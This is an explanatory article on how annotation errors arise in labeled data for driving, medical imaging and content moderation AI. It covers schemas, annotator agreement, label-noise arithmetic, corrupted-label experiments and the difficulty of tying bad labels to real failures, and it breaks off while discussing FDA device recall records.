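# Bad Labels and Real Failures: Tracing Annotation Errors in Medical, Driving and Content Moderation AI

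## How do human labels get into a safety-critical system, and how do they go wrong?

A label, or annotation, is the answer someone attaches to a piece of data so that a model can learn from it or engineers can test the model against it. It may be the word "pedestrian" next to a box around a person in a street photograph, "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray, or "harassment" on a social media post. Cars that brake for pedestrians, software that looks for disease in scans and filters that remove abusive posts commonly rely on models trained on many thousands of labeled examples. During training, a model adjusts its internal numbers until its answers come close to the labels. The labels therefore largely determine what the model treats as a pedestrian or as pneumonia, and the model can learn their mistakes.

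### From the camera to the car

Suppose a camera on a test car photographs a woman pushing an e-scooter past a shop. A parked van hides her legs, and the shop window shows her reflection.

Before anyone can label this picture, somebody has to write the label schema, the list of classes and attributes that annotators (the people who produce labels) may choose from. Schemas differ a lot. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the driving dataset nuImages, which has up to 23 classes of object, plus attributes such as "child" and "wheelchair". Rasch and Pai released 8,706 street images from Gothenburg in *MicroVision* (2026). Under their rules, the woman and the scooter are two objects, a pedestrian and an e-scooter. If she were riding it, the two would be one object, an "e-scooterist". *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) instead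 gives a rider and her vehicle separate boxes.

The labelling instructions come next. These are the written rules on what to mark, what to ignore and how to settle doubtful cases, and they need to cover the woman's hidden legs. Rasch and Pai's annotators draw the box around whatever is visible, while the EuroCity annotators estimate the whole body. Either box can be right, depending on what the car will do with it. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, also chose the whole body, because software that predicts where a person will walk needs the point where the feet touch the ground. Their annotators ignore reflections, since a pedestrian reflected in a window could make the car brake unnecessarily. Their rules come from a simplified demonstration by researchers, and no carmaker is known to use them.

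Carmakers often leave labeling to other companies. In the demonstration by Peng and colleagues, a carmaker hires a supplier to build the perception system, and the supplier hires an annotation vendor. Instructions can change as they pass from one company to the next. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people at six companies and four research institutes in Europe. One said that a carmaker's requirements may be "incomplete or altered" by the time they reach annotators, and another complained of guidelines that ran to 140 pages. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same project, reported teams that were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, and rules that changed halfway through a project. These interviews are good evidence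 that such problems happen, but they don't show how often, and they don't connect any of the problems to a crash.

The annotator then opens the picture, often with boxes already on it. Rasch and Pai had a model draw the first boxes and three people correct them, then trained a new model on the corrections to draw boxes on the next batch. This saves a lot of labour. For the driving dataset *InfraParis* (2023), a professional company took about an hour and a half to label every pixel of each image by hand, and the researchers spent another 20 minutes checking it. But *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, reports that people who check a machine's suggestion are more likely to confirm it than to disagree. If the model drew no box around the woman, a tired annotator may not add one.

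The labels are then reviewed. A professional company checked and corrected those for *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), a dataset of road intersections, in three rounds. Peng and colleagues have the vendor deliver 1,000 frames a week, and a quality team audits 10% of them, leaving 900 that it never opens. The customer rejects a batch if annotators missed 1% or more of the road users.

Engineers then divide the images. Rasch and Pai put 80% in a training set, from which the model learns; 10% in a validation set, which engineers generally use to compare versions during development; and 10% in a test set, which they hold back for the final score. Rasch and Pai kept images from the same scene together, so that nearly identical pictures of the same woman could not end up in different sets and make the test too easy. The labels on the test set are the reference standard, which engineers often call "ground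 truth". A model's score is how well its answers match those labels. If the score and the company's other tests, if any, are good enough, the company puts the model in the car.

Training and test labels usually come from the same process, with the same schema, instructions and annotators. A mistake in that process can therefore affect both the labels a model learns from and the labels it is tested against.

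### Who does the labelling

To get crowdsourced labels, a company hires many people by the task, usually through a platform or vendor. These workers usually have no specialist training. For years the best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers posted small jobs and approved workers picked them up. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it opened in 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Amazon scheduled it to close on 30 September 2026.

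Annotation companies, by contrast, employ annotators directly, often in shared offices, with an experienced reviewer over each small team. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) asked four such companies and Mechanical Turk workers to outline the surgical instruments in video frames from keyhole surgery. About 20% of the crowd's images were spam, meaning deliberately careless work done to collect the payment. The companies delivered no spam and charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the crowd cost. The study covered only one task and four companies, so it does not prove that employees always label better.

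Even with detailed instructions, the companies' internal reviewers did little to improve the outlines. Typical quality did not change at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions helped more. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues found in an earlier paper, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), that adding example pictures cut severe errors by a median of about 34% across the five providers, while longer text made no significant difference. The professional annotators they surveyed also named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work.

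A company can instead use its own staff, who are closer to the engineers. But they may pass on labeling rules in meetings without writing them down, as one of the carmaker's employees told Saeeda and colleagues.

Medical labels often need clinicians, but medical training doesn't prevent labeling errors when a question is unclear. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 members of Google Health teams that were building AI for eye, skin, radiology and pathology images. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and read the history, but a doctor labeling images may see only one picture. Labeling guidelines ran from two to 87 pages, and some specialists felt no need to read them. The best annotator on a glaucoma project was an optometrist who followed the guidelines closely. On a pathology project, half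 of the annotators interpreted a question one way and half another, which made at least half of the dataset useless.

Some labels come from software rather than an annotator. A hospital may have hundreds of thousands of old X-rays, each with a report that a radiologist wrote for the treating doctor. A text-mining program can search those reports and turn "no sign of pneumonia" into the label "pneumonia: absent". This is fast and cheap, but nobody looks at the image again. If the program misreads a phrase, it will repeat the error in every report that contains the phrase. It also cannot recover a minor finding that the radiologist left out of the report.

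### Votes, adjudication and kappa

When several annotators label the same item, someone has to combine their answers into one label. The simplest way is a majority vote. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). This improvement depends heavily on independence. If all three misread a rule in the same way, the majority vote will repeat their mistake.

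Majority voting also treats the minority label as wrong. If a post contains an insult that only speakers of one dialect recognise, two annotators may miss it while a third flags it, and the vote then discards the only informed answer. Munir and colleagues criticise majority voting for treating such disagreement as noise. Adjudication is slower. Annotators discuss the disputed item or a senior expert decides it, which helps when the expert knows more than the annotators. Neither method reopens items on which all the annotators agreed.

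Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same item. The raw percentage can mislead when one answer is rare, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 scans as positive and give the same label to 90 of the 100. If each had picked those 10 positives at random, both would say "positive" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of scans and "negative" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is so low because, of the 15 scans that at least one annotator marked positive, both marked only 5.

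Freeman and colleagues describe a real case of the same problem. One annotator worked much faster than the others and had passable accuracy on a hidden set of scans with known answers. When the team checked the diseased scans separately, they found that this person had recognised almost none of them. Answering "no disease" nearly every time is mostly correct when disease is rare. Kappa would have revealed this pattern, because a person who always answers "no" scores exactly 0 against anyone who sometimes answers "yes".

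Rasch and Pai had three annotators independently label 258 street images and found an average agreement (kappa) of 0.824. Kappa was 0.963 for large objects, 0.783 for small ones and only 0.670 for small parked e-scooters. Two thirds of the objects in their dataset are small, so the 0.783 figure applies to most of them.

A high kappa does not mean that the labels are right. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that the process gives repeatable answers. They treat validity, or whether the labels capture what the team wanted to measure, as a separate question. Several interviewees knew this but still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expect to see it.

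### Four kinds of fault

A random label error is a slip without a pattern. An annotator means to click "pedestrian", clicks "cyclist" instead, and then labels the next 200 boxes correctly. Such slips tend to average out over many examples, but they matter more in a small test set.

A systematic label error repeats the same mistake on the same kind of item. For example, an annotator might label everyone standing next to a parked bicycle as a cyclist, although they count as pedestrians under the instructions. A model can learn this mistake as a rule. A reviewer who knows the instructions can catch it if the sample under review includes such cases.

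A schema fault is a problem with the list of labels itself. A list might offer only "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" when a man in a powered wheelchair crosses the road. Every available label is then wrong, and even a careful annotator can only choose the least bad one. A schema can also measure the wrong thing. If a platform wants to find harassment but asks annotators whether a post contains a swear word, they may answer every question correctly and still miss a polite threat.

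With an instruction fault, the classes are fine but the rules lead annotators to label incorrectly. For example, an engineer trying to exclude reflections might write "ignore any figure in glass". Annotators who follow that rule would draw no box around people waiting inside glass bus shelters.

A reviewer who checks only whether annotators followed the rules will miss schema faults and instruction faults, because in both cases the annotators did follow the rules. In the bus shelter picture, the reviewer sees no box, checks the rule and passes the image. Three annotators would all leave the same people out, so agreement would be high and a vote or an adjudicator would have no dispute to settle. The test set omits these people too, so a model that ignores them matches the reference standard, while a model that correctly detects them is penalized for false alarms.

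The field's vocabulary can also hide the problem. Harvey and colleagues use "error" only when an annotator did not follow instructions, and they treat missing information in the instructions as a separate fault that needs a different fix. The distinction is useful because retraining annotators will not fix a bad rule. But under this definition, a dataset could have an error rate of zero and still leave out everyone in a bus shelter, if the instructions did not call for labeling them.

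Omissions similar to the wheelchair example do happen in industry. One supplier's head of research told Saeeda and colleagues about a schema that had no trams because it came from the United States. Rasch and Pai deliberately left mopeds and large cargo cycles out of their schema because these were rare in their images. Since they disclosed this, the choice is reasonable for a research dataset, but it would be a bad one for a car that has to share the road with cargo cycles. Neither omission is known to have caused an accident.

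Finding such a gap requires comparing the labeling rules with what appears on real streets and with the job the system will do. Annotators are well placed to notice gaps because they look at more of the images than anyone else. The *InfraParis* team asked its annotators to mark doubtful things as "unlabeled" and to write down any type of object the list did not cover. But annotators can only object to a rule if they know what the labels are for, and a machine learning expert at one supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators sometimes don't know this.

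## When does a wrong label make a model fail?

The number of wrong labels matters less than which items have them and whether the errors are all in the same direction. Some models still answer correctly after learning from datasets in which half of the labels are wrong, while others fail because of a few dozen mistakes.

### How omissions move the threshold

Picture a large set of image patches that all look alike to a model: an upright shape, half in shadow. Some are pedestrians and the rest are signposts. Call the true share of pedestrians η (the Greek letter eta). Annotators fail to label a share ρ1 of the pedestrians, and they wrongly put "pedestrian" on a share ρ0 of the signposts. The share of patches that end up with the label "pedestrian" is then:

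P(labeled pedestrian) = (1 − ρ1)η + ρ0(1 − η)

The first term counts the pedestrians labelled correctly, and the second counts the signposts mislabelled as pedestrians. The model is never given η. With enough examples, standard training moves its score for such a patch toward the share of these patches labelled "pedestrian", and if the score passes 0.5, the model outputs "pedestrian". In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues analyse this kind of error, where the chance of a flip depends only on the item's true class.

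Suppose first that annotators err equally often in both directions, so that ρ1 = ρ0 = ρ. The formula becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η, which exceeds 0.5 when (1 − 2ρ)η is greater than 0.5 − ρ, or half of (1 − 2ρ). As long as ρ is below one half, dividing both sides by (1 − 2ρ) gives η > 0.5, the same rule a model would learn from perfect labels. If annotators flip 20% of labels each way, a patch with η = 0.6 gets a score of 0.56 instead of 0.6, so the model is less confident but gives the same answer.

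This result holds only for a threshold of 0.5, and a safety-critical system may well use another. A carmaker that considers a missed pedestrian much worse than needless braking might set the threshold at 0.3. With 20% of labels flipped each way, the score passes 0.3 once η exceeds about 0.17, so the car brakes more often than its engineers intended. At a threshold of 0.1, the car would treat every object as a pedestrian, because no score falls below 0.2.

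Now suppose that annotators miss some pedestrians but never label anything else as one. Then ρ0 = 0, the score is (1 − ρ1)η, and the model predicts "pedestrian" only when η exceeds 0.5/(1 − ρ1). If 30% of pedestrians have no label, this threshold is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. A person in plain daylight, with η = 0.99, still scores 0.69, so the model detects them. It no longer detects doubtful cases with η between 50% and 71%, such as a shape half in shadow. If annotators miss more than half of the pedestrians, the score is below 0.5 even when η = 1, so the model never predicts "pedestrian".

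In principle, the repair is easy. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a gamma-ray astronomy paper, explains that under this noise model a classifier can still learn the best possible ranking of items from the wrong labels, and only the threshold is off. In the pedestrian example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.35 corrects the error exactly. But the engineers would have to know that 30% of the pedestrians are unlabeled, which the dataset doesn't show. The repair also assumes that annotators miss every kind of pedestrian equally often.

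Real driving datasets often leave objects unlabeled. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers relabel well-known image datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object's class. In the street scenes of Cityscapes, they found 5,249 missing boxes, equal to 8.4% of the original number, and only 85 boxes with the wrong class. In the driving dataset KITTI, the missing boxes came to 57% of the original number, but this count included objects in regions that KITTI's makers had marked as "don't care". When Penquitt and colleagues kept only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class the crowdworkers largely agreed on, the missing share fell to 2.4%. Most of the unlabeled objects were small, hidden or crowded together.

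### Errors that depend on the item

If annotators mostly miss small and hidden people, ρ1 is higher for those people than for others. Suppose they leave out 2% of nearby pedestrians and 60% of distant ones. The threshold for nearby people rises only to 51%, while distant people can never reach theirs. Adjusting the model's threshold no longer helps much, because a distant shape that is 90% likely to be a person gets a score of 0.36, while a nearby shape that is 50% likely gets 0.49. The model ranks the less likely person higher, so any threshold low enough to catch the distant shape will also catch the nearby one.

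A low overall error rate can hide this when the affected group is rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a batch are crouching beside parked cars, and annotators miss 60 of them and nobody else. The overall miss rate is 0.6%, so the batch would pass the 1% limit in the demonstration by Peng and colleagues. Yet a model trained on it could learn that crouching people are background. A moderation model could learn to miss insults in a rare dialect in the same way.

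*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the pattern of label errors matters, using 107,180 microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. A program corrupted the training labels. When it replaced a fifth of them with random other classes, an ordinary network's best accuracy was 94.4%, and when it replaced half, the best accuracy was 93.8%. In another run, the program also corrupted about half of the labels but favoured the wrong classes that a separate model scored as most plausible for each image, and best accuracy fell to 76.6%.

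The difference makes sense because random replacement leaves the right class with half of the labels and gives each of the eight wrong classes about 6%, so the right class is easy to pick out. When the wrong labels go mainly to a similar-looking class, that class gets nearly as many labels as the right one. Random errors also make the network fail once they are frequent enough. With 90% of labels replaced, each wrong class is slightly more common than the right one, and the network's best accuracy was 13.4%.

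### Memorisation

The arithmetic so far assumes that a model learns the typical label for items that look alike. A large network can also learn the label of each training image, because it has enough adjustable numbers to store each one's peculiarities. Early in training it mostly picks up patterns that many images share, since these reduce its errors fastest. A random wrong label fits no shared pattern, so the network usually learns it later, by memorising that image.

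In Ma and colleagues' results, the network that reached 93.8% accuracy with half of its labels randomly replaced averaged only 52.3% over the last five epochs, or passes through the training data. With a fifth of the labels replaced, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 84.0%. Both final figures are close to the share of correct labels. A model that copied the label of the most similar training image would score about the same.

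Engineers can limit the damage with early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that does best on the validation set. The version chosen this way scored 93.0%, even though the validation labels were corrupted too. Early stopping gave much less protection against lookalike errors. The chosen version scored 76.3%, and even the best version available did only slightly better. A network learns systematic label errors early because they recur across many images, as true patterns do.

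Some training methods set aside items that are hard for the network to fit, on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong. Several of these methods raised accuracy under lookalike errors from 76.6% to above 90% on the bowel images. On a dataset of 10,015 skin images, however, one such method, Co-teaching, discarded every correctly labeled example of two uncommon classes early in training and then scored zero on both. Rare lesions are also hard to fit, so the method treated them as labeling mistakes. Only a fifth of the labels in that run were wrong, and ordinary training did better overall, peaking at 80.6% against 74.4% for Co-teaching.

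### Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers can test whether wrong labels cause a model to fail by adding errors to the training labels of a dataset they trust, then comparing the resulting models on unaltered test labels. This gives much stronger evidence of cause than comparing two datasets that also differ in many other ways.

In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) added errors to the labels of a set of 500 ultrasound images of the heart. The task was to outline two chambers and the heart muscle. Doctors can use these outlines to estimate how well the heart pumps. The researchers left parts of structures unlabeled, shrank or enlarged outlines, or gave one structure the label of another. In some runs they applied the errors to structures at random, and in others they always made the same error on the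 same structure, for instance merging the muscle with the left ventricle.

A U-Net, a standard network, lost little performance even with heavy random error in its labels. Systematic errors reduced performance more, especially shrunken outlines and merged structures, although Islam and colleagues still describe it as strong with up to half of the images affected. That limit fits the formula, because η is close to 1 in the middle of a chamber, so a model can get a pixel there right as long as most of its labels are right. At the edge of a chamber, η is nearer one half, and labels that always shrink the outline can move the learned edge inward. The test set held only about 50 images from one public dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare heart conditions.

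Label errors did more harm to driving models in a similar test. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues trained a detector on 598 KITTI images for *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025). They graded it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects, placing boxes accurately and ranking real objects above false alarms. The detector scored 47.2 with the original labels, 41.9 with a random 20% of the boxes removed, and 29.4 with half removed. Adding one false box to each image lowered the score to 41.6, about the same as removing 20%. Slightly shifting and resizing boxes in a fifth of the images did more harm than either of these, lowering the score to 39.4.

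These losses are larger than a shifted threshold would explain, since mean average precision depends on the ranking of detections, and randomly omitting labels should not change that ranking. But this theory assumes unlimited data, and the training set had only 598 images. Training also treats every unlabeled pedestrian as background. Using 50% more images did not solve the problem. The score with the original labels rose to 51.6, but removing half of the boxes still lowered it to 32.8.

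*Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) reports nearly the opposite result. Raising the rate of missing labels to 60% lowered mean average precision by less than two points, whereas inaccurate boxes at a 30% noise level cut it by nearly half. The objects' small size probably explains part of the harm from inaccurate boxes. If an annotator places a 10-pixel square box three pixels too far right and three too low, that box and the correct one share only 32% of the area they jointly cover. For a 100-pixel box, the same error leaves an overlap of 89%. It is harder to say why the missing labels did so little harm. The images, objects and detector all differed from those in the KITTI experiment.

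Labels can also be misplaced when no annotator has made a mistake. Developers can take training labels for lane markings and road edges from an existing map by cutting out the area around the car's recorded position. If that position is wrong, every label in the scene is wrong too. Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, simulated such errors in the training data of a model that draws road maps from sensor data. With accurate positions, the model's mean average precision was 45.8. With a slight error in the car's heading, it was 45.7. Position errors of up to 2 metres lowered it to 42.1 when they varied independently from moment to moment, and to 27.0 when they changed smoothly.

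Part of that gap comes from the size of the errors, because most of the jumps were under a metre. Direction probably matters too, because independent jumps partly cancel out between neighbouring moments, while a slow drift shifts many consecutive labels the same way. The models trained for only 12 epochs, so longer training might change the numbers.

The results differ too much to give a safe percentage of wrong labels. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) tested a model that classifies every point in a car's laser scans. Corrupting 2% to 5% of the labels made little difference, but corrupting 10% lowered its score from 58.1 to 33.0. The heart network still did well with far more than 10% of its labels wrong. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 medical studies in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction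 problems* and found the same split, with some research concluding that networks tolerate corrupted labels but most finding substantial harm.

In all the experiments described here, the researchers used programs to add the label errors. Annotators' mistakes tend to cluster on difficult items, and the results on bowel images suggest that these mistakes do more harm than the same number scattered at random. Experiments that remove boxes at random may therefore underestimate the effect of real omissions.

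### When the test labels are wrong

Wrong test labels do not change how a model behaves. They change what its developers believe about it, and so whether they release it.

Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with a disease and 900 without it. The reference standard misses 20 of the diseased patients and is otherwise correct, so only 80 patients are labeled as diseased. A model trained on labels from the same process may learn to miss the same 20. If it flags the other 80, its measured sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it finds) is 100%, but its true sensitivity is 80%.

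A second model also finds 80 of the 100 diseased patients, but its misses are independent of the reference standard's. On average, it flags 64 of the 80 patients labelled diseased, so its measured sensitivity is 80%, the same as its true sensitivity. It also flags 16 of the 20 patients the reference standard missed, and the test counts these as false alarms. A perfect model would flag all 20, so the test would count even more false alarms. The table assumes that none of the models flags a healthy patient.

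| Model | Diseased patients found | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | Correct findings counted as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the reference standard's misses | 80 | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| Makes independent misses | 80 | 80% | 80% | 16 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 100% | 100% | 20 |

The first model is the best of the three by this test. A larger test set would not help if the same process produced its labels.

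*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* describes a network trained on the majority diagnosis of several dermatologists, who judged the images by eye. Its accuracy was 75.0% when measured against dermatologists' labels but 64.2% against biopsy results. A developer with only the dermatologists' labels would have seen the higher figure and had no reason to suspect a problem. Against biopsy, the network's sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that a test correctly clears) were close to the dermatologists' own, which suggests that it had learned their mistakes along with their skill. A network trained on biopsy results was 73.8% accurate against biopsy.

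*Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* reached a similar conclusion in an experiment on detecting tartar in dental X-rays. Wrong training labels hurt the model, but the full harm showed only when the test labels were accurate. This may also help to explain a result in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, where researchers flipped up to 32% of the labels on chest X-rays. Scores fell more steeply on a dataset from two Korean hospitals than on two large public datasets, NIH and CheXpert. The public datasets gave lower scores even before any flipping. CheXpert's training labels were generated by software from radiology reports. If the public labels already contained many errors, adding more would make less difference.

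The distortion can also differ between groups of patients, for example when doctors have often missed a disease in one group. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, warns of this and recommends rechecking results under different assumptions about the labels.

In driving data, fuller test labels can reverse a comparison between models. Penquitt and colleagues tested three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels. Their average precision was between 65 and 79 against those labels, but about 27 against the new crowdsourced ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that had not been tuned to KITTI, rose from 29 to 39 and overtook them. The new labels probably turned some of its "false alarms" into correct detections. But the other three also lost points for missing objects in the "don't care" regions, which KITTI's makers had chosen to exclude. Across all four datasets,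 rankings stayed largely stable, and on Cityscapes all six detectors scored higher with the new labels.

Even modest label errors can decide which of two similar models looks better. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test with Argoverse 2, a driving dataset whose labels mark each object's position in three dimensions. The researchers treated the original test labels as correct, then shifted them at random by amounts that matched the errors they had measured in real annotations. The same detector scored lower against the shifted labels, and the drop was larger than the margin that had once made it the best on that benchmark.

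## What would prove that bad labels caused a failure, and why is it so rarely shown?

Experiments with corrupted labels show that bad labels can make a model fail. It is harder to show that they caused a failure in one hospital or on one road, because an investigator has to connect a particular labeling mistake to a particular event. For example, if a car with driver-assistance software hit a man as he stepped out of a glass bus shelter, the investigator would have to connect the crash to a labeling mistake caused by the earlier instruction to "ignore any figure in glass".

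To show the label fault, the investigator first needs the written instruction and some images in which annotators followed it and drew no box around people in shelters. The investigator must also show that the software version the car was running that day was trained on those images with those labels, because the carmaker may have relabeled them a year earlier or trained that version on other data.

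The model then has to make a matching error. If it misses people in glass shelters much more often than people who are equally far away and equally well lit, the pattern fits the instruction. If it misses both groups equally often, something else is probably wrong. The error also has to explain the crash. The car's logs might show that the model never detected the man, or that it detected him in time but the braking software reacted too late.

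Finally, the investigator needs evidence that correct labels would have prevented the crash. If an advertising panel hid the man until half a second before the impact, even a perfect detector would not have saved him.

Usually no single party has all of this evidence. The annotation vendor may have the labeling instructions, the carmaker has the model and its training data, and the police have the crash report. A hospital may know that the software missed a tumour without knowing who labeled the scans used to train it.

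### Three grades of evidence

Hardly any public case has evidence for every step from bad label to failure, so it helps to grade cases by the strength of their evidence. In a documented link, an investigation or the operator names a label fault as a cause of a deployed system's failure. In an inferred link, investigators judge a label fault a likely cause but have not tested it. The weakest grade is a fault without a known failure, where someone has shown or reported bad labels or instructions but nobody has linked them to a deployed system's failure.

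If the carmaker blamed the instruction about glass in its recall notice, the bus shelter case would be a documented link. If outside engineers noticed that the cars kept failing to detect people in shelters and suspected the labels, it would be an inferred link. If a former annotator published the instruction and nobody knew of a crash, it would be a fault without a known failure.

A documented link between bad labels and a failure may not have been tested. It may rest only on the word of the company, which may find it more convenient to blame a vendor's labels than its own design. Labeling errors with no known failure may still have caused failures that nobody investigated.

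### Testing the cause

The most direct test is to retrain the model. Engineers correct the suspect labels, leave everything else as it was, train again and run both models on the recording from the crash. They need several models of each kind, because training starts from random numbers and uses the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data can give different results for a borderline image. If nine out of ten models trained on the old labels fail to detect the man and only one out of ten trained on the corrected labels does, the labels are very probably the reason. This tests only the detector. To show that the car would have stopped, the engineers also have to rerun the braking software and consider what the driver would have done.

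Ordinary repairs rarely show whether bad labels caused a failure. A company wants to fix the problem quickly, so it may add new images, correct labels and change a threshold in the same update. If the next version no longer makes the mistake, nobody can tell which change fixed it.

Retraining is also expensive, and engineers have to suspect certain labels before they can correct them. Data attribution methods can help with both problems by estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output. The best-known are influence functions, an older statistical tool that Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They estimate how an output would change if engineers removed one training example, without retraining the model:

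change in output ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here n is the number of training examples. The term gᵢ describes how the model's error on example i changes as each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) increases, and g describes how the output under investigation changes. H describes how steeply the average training error rises as the weights move away from their trained values, which is roughly how tightly the whole dataset constrains them. An example has a large influence if its error is sensitive to weights that matter for the output and that the rest of the data constrains only loosely.

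For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is its score for 20 image patches it cannot distinguish. Annotators labeled nine of them "pedestrian" and 11 "background". If the model minimizes half the squared error, the score settles at the average label, 9/20 or 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5. For a patch labeled "background", gᵢ is 0.45, while g and H are both 1. The formula predicts that removing the patch will raise the score by 0.45/20, or 0.0225. The true rise, from 9/20 to 9/19, is 0.0237.

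If three of the "background" patches are really pedestrians, the formula predicts that removing them will raise the score to 0.5175. The actual new score is 9/17, or 0.529. With either score, the model now answers "pedestrian". Correcting the three labels instead would raise the score to 12/20, or 0.60. Removing a wrong label and correcting it are therefore different tests, and an investigator usually wants to know what the correction would have done.

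This method is hard to apply to large networks. With 10 million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, so a program has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has minimized the error and that a small change in the data moves the weights only slightly, and large networks often break both assumptions. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae, Ng and colleagues explained much of this error in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). In a large network, the estimates are closer to the effect of slightly adjusting the trained model than to the effect of retraining it from scratch.

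*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse, Bae and colleagues, later applied an approximate version of the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) works backwards through the steps of the original training run and predicts the results of real retraining much more accurately than earlier methods. However, it has to repeat this computationally intensive process for every output it explains. It also requires reproducing the training run exactly, which an outside investigator normally can't do without the training data or a record of the run.

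Systematic label errors are especially hard to find this way. If the labels in 5,000 images omit people in bus shelters, removing one image changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the same mistake from the other 4,999. Engineers can add up the estimates for the whole group, but the approximation tends to get worse as the group grows. Even in the tiny model, the formula's error is about ten times as large for three patches as for one. A gap in the schema can be even harder to find. If the training images contain no powered wheelchairs because nobody thought to collect or label them, there is no bad example to find.

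### What developers report

Few developers publish such tests, so much of what is known about data problems in practice comes from interviews. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google (2021) interviewed 53 developers, founders and technical leads in India, the US and East and West Africa who worked on AI for purposes such as cancer detection, road safety and wildlife protection. They looked for data cascades, which they defined as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

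Most of these problems had little to do with labels. The most common type, reported by 54.7% of the interviewees, arose when real-world conditions differed from clean training data. For example, wind moved a traffic camera, or a drop of oil on an image caused the model to wrongly detect cancer. These problems also took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always did so after release.

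Accounts of bad labels fall mainly under another type, in which developers had to make decisions about data without knowing enough about the field. 43.4% reported this type, but it also includes unrepresentative samples, so the study gives no figure for labels alone. Developers could seldom measure directly whether subjective labels were sound. They usually found problems when they reviewed the data by hand with clients or partners, or when something went wrong later.

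One developer in India trained a model on insurers' past decisions to accept or refuse claims, and estimated that 10–15% of those decisions were wrong. The insurers had made these decisions in the course of ordinary business, not to label data, and the developer saw no way to correct them.

Another team in India released a model that predicted where poachers would strike. Wildlife patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team then learned that most past attacks were missing from its data. If those gaps count as missing labels, this account documents much of the causal chain, including a labeling fault, a released model and an error that the fault could explain. But the only harm it describes is the risk that patrols would go to the wrong places, and Sambasivan and colleagues do not report comparing the model with one trained on complete records.

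Interviews like these can't establish how often bad labels cause failures. The 92% is a share of people, not of projects or released systems, and the researchers found many of these people through professional networks and personal contacts. They did not inspect the datasets or watch the teams at work. A developer may believe that the labels caused a failure without having retrained the model, and may find it easier to blame the data than the design. The figure could also be too low, because people can't report problems they never discovered, and the paper describes the most severe cascades as "completely unknown to practitioners".

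### What recall records can show

Medical devices leave a more formal record. When a company recalls a device in the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists a root cause in a public database. The company does most of the analysis, and the FDA checks that the company's reasoning makes sense. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls among 878 AI-enabled devices cleared through the FDA's usual route, 510(k). The most common cause was "software design", with 68 recalls (42%). Another 37 (23%) were still "under investigation by firm", compared with 9% of recalls of other devices.

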